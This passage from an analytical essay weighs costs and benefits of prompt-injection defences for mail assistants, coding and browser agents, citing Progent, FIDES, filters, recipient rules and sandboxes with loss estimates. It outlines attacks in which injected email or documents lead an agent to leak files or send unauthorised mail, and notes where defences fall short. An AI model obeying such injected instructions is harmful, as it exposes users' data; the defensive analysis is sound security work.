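Among architectural defences, *Adaptive Evaluation* classes the dual-model design as a rebuild and CaMeL as a rewrite. Progent is easier to add because it can run as a proxy between the agent and its tools. In the paper's own small test with a 7-billion-parameter model, Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, but task completion under attack also fell, from 45% to 27%. The agent needed about 15 times as many model calls because another model wrote and updated Progent's rules. An attack designed to fool that model did no better than the standard one, though according to the paper the attack may have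 been weak. The mail assistant could avoid the extra calls with a few rules written by hand.

A company that buys a finished assistant can't do any of this inside the product, but it can filter incoming mail before the product receives it. This makes filters more attractive to the buyer. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* compares filters to the web application firewalls that companies put in front of insecure software they can't properly harden, and calls them at best a safety net.

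The buyer can also restrict the systems around the product. Cisco, which sells network equipment, recommends containing the damage with network controls and limits on which programs can run. Those measures suit an agent that runs code on the company's computers, but they won't stop an assistant from sending contract prices by ordinary email. To prevent that, the buyer needs correct file permissions and a rule in its own mail server limiting who can receive the assistant's email. If the product sends mail through the supplier's servers, the buyer may have to disable sending or choose another product.

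### When Microsoft recommends FIDES

FIDES, the information-flow control in Microsoft's Agent Framework, is an intermediate option because developers can add it without changing the agent's usual loop. Microsoft's reasons for using it include untrusted content, tools that an attacker could misuse, data of mixed sensitivity that needs a fixed rule about where it may go, and a need to record each security decision for compliance. Microsoft also warns that FIDES adds overhead to every tool call, so it recommends ordinary tool calls for prototypes and for agents without privileged tools.

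This advice is sensible, but it contains no figures and doesn't mention the value of lost tasks. A company could have all four reasons to use FIDES and still lose more from blocked replies than it gains in security.

Microsoft's claim that a team can switch FIDES on later without changing its tools is slightly optimistic. In Microsoft's example, the code that labels a bug report is inside the tool that fetches it, so a team that postpones FIDES will probably have to add labels to its data sources later.

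Hiding untrusted text from the main model means it processes fewer tokens on long emails, which partly offsets the cost of the second model. If most emails are short, the extra call could easily cost more than it saves.

### Five kinds of system

| System | Main danger | First defence to consider | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without tools | A harmful or embarrassing answer | A filter, or none | Access to private data |
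| Document question-answering | Revealing files the user may not open | File permissions | All users may read every file |
| Mail assistant | Stolen files and unauthorised email | A recipient rule | The rule blocks many genuine replies |
| Coding agent | Stolen credentials and damaged files | A sandbox | Most tasks need unrestricted internet access |
| Browser agent | Misuse of accounts the user is logged in to | Limits on sites and accounts, plus a check on actions | The agent needs only a few known sites |

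A chatbot without tools has little for permissions to restrict except the links and images in its answers. If a bad answer would do the company almost no harm, a filter isn't worth its false alarms either. A filter is easier to justify for a bank's public chatbot, because one embarrassing answer can attract a lot of attention.

Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025) published a similar calculation for document question-answering in *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*. They attacked a small model connected to synthetic names and social security numbers, then used estimates of data-breach costs to convert the attacks' success rates into dollars.

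| Defence | Expected loss | Loss prevented per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| None | $313,712 | – |
| Access control | $18,966 | 9.83 |
| Removal of personal details | $134,425 | 5.97 |
| NeMo Guardrails on the output | $312,256 | 0.05 |

The ranking of the defences is plausible, but the size of the gap between them isn't reliable. Moulton and colleagues assumed that every defence cost $30,000 and simulated access control by making all the sensitive records unavailable. They didn't count the legitimate questions this would leave unanswered. If those answers were worth about $265,000, access control would only break even. In the test, access control also stopped all 500 direct prompt injections, which is surprising because hiding records shouldn't by itself make a model ignore a command. The losses are per attack scenario, so they can't be used directly in a yearly budget.

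In document systems, resistance to injection can also cause errors that are harder to notice, because a model can resist by silently leaving out part of the text. Hermon and colleagues tested this with tasks such as translation and editing. The most secure models, which had special training against injection, followed only 0.7% of the inserted instructions but dropped the inserted text in 26–29% of cases. That does little harm in a short summary, but a company that translates contracts could lose a clause without noticing.

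For coding agents, a sandbox is a better first defence than strict rules on individual commands, which block too much legitimate work. Adding a model to check every tool call can greatly increase token use. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), two such checkers roughly quadrupled it on 286 coding tasks.

Security instructions in the agent's prompt are much cheaper. *SkillShield* (2026) puts the one-time cost of generating a set at $0.10–0.50. The instructions add about 2,400 tokens to the prompt and require no extra model calls. But they depend on the model following them, so the paper recommends them only as an inexpensive first layer.

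Browser agents are the hardest of the five to protect with fixed rules, so the company will probably have to rely more on a resistant model and on checks of the agent's actions than it would for a mail assistant. If the agent only orders supplies from three websites, though, a fixed list of allowed sites is practical.

### Starting with a filter or with permissions

A team can often have a filter running in logging mode within days, without redesigning the agent or interrupting users. The team can then check the log for attacks and use real data in its estimates. A filter can also catch attacks whose only effect is a false summary, which permission rules don't prevent. A filter is therefore a good first step when the company can't change the product, can't say in advance which actions are harmful, or would lose a lot of legitimate work to a strict rule. The company can also rely on it for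 protection, but only if false alarms are rare, most attackers are unsophisticated, and successful attacks would cause losses it can absorb.

Restricting permissions is the better first step when a single successful attack could be very costly. Suppose one targeted theft costs $500,000 instead of $20,000, while a copied attack still costs $20,000. With the resistant model, the filter option rises to about $340,000 a year and the permissions option to $130,000. A targeted attacker might first break into an approved supplier's mailbox, so the rule may prevent less than 90% of these losses. Even if it prevented only half, the permissions option would cost about $226,000 a year. These figures are averages, so they understate the danger to a company that couldn't survive one large leak.

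Estimates of the benefit of permissions also depend less on guesses about how many attackers will adapt, because a rule that blocks email to unapproved addresses works however the injection is worded. Such rules suit systems that repeat a few tasks and whose harmful actions are easy to define.

Before choosing, the company could run both the filter and the recipient rule for two weeks without letting them block anything. It could then count the filter's false alarms and the genuine replies the rule would have stopped, and use those counts to replace two of the inputs that most affect the ranking.
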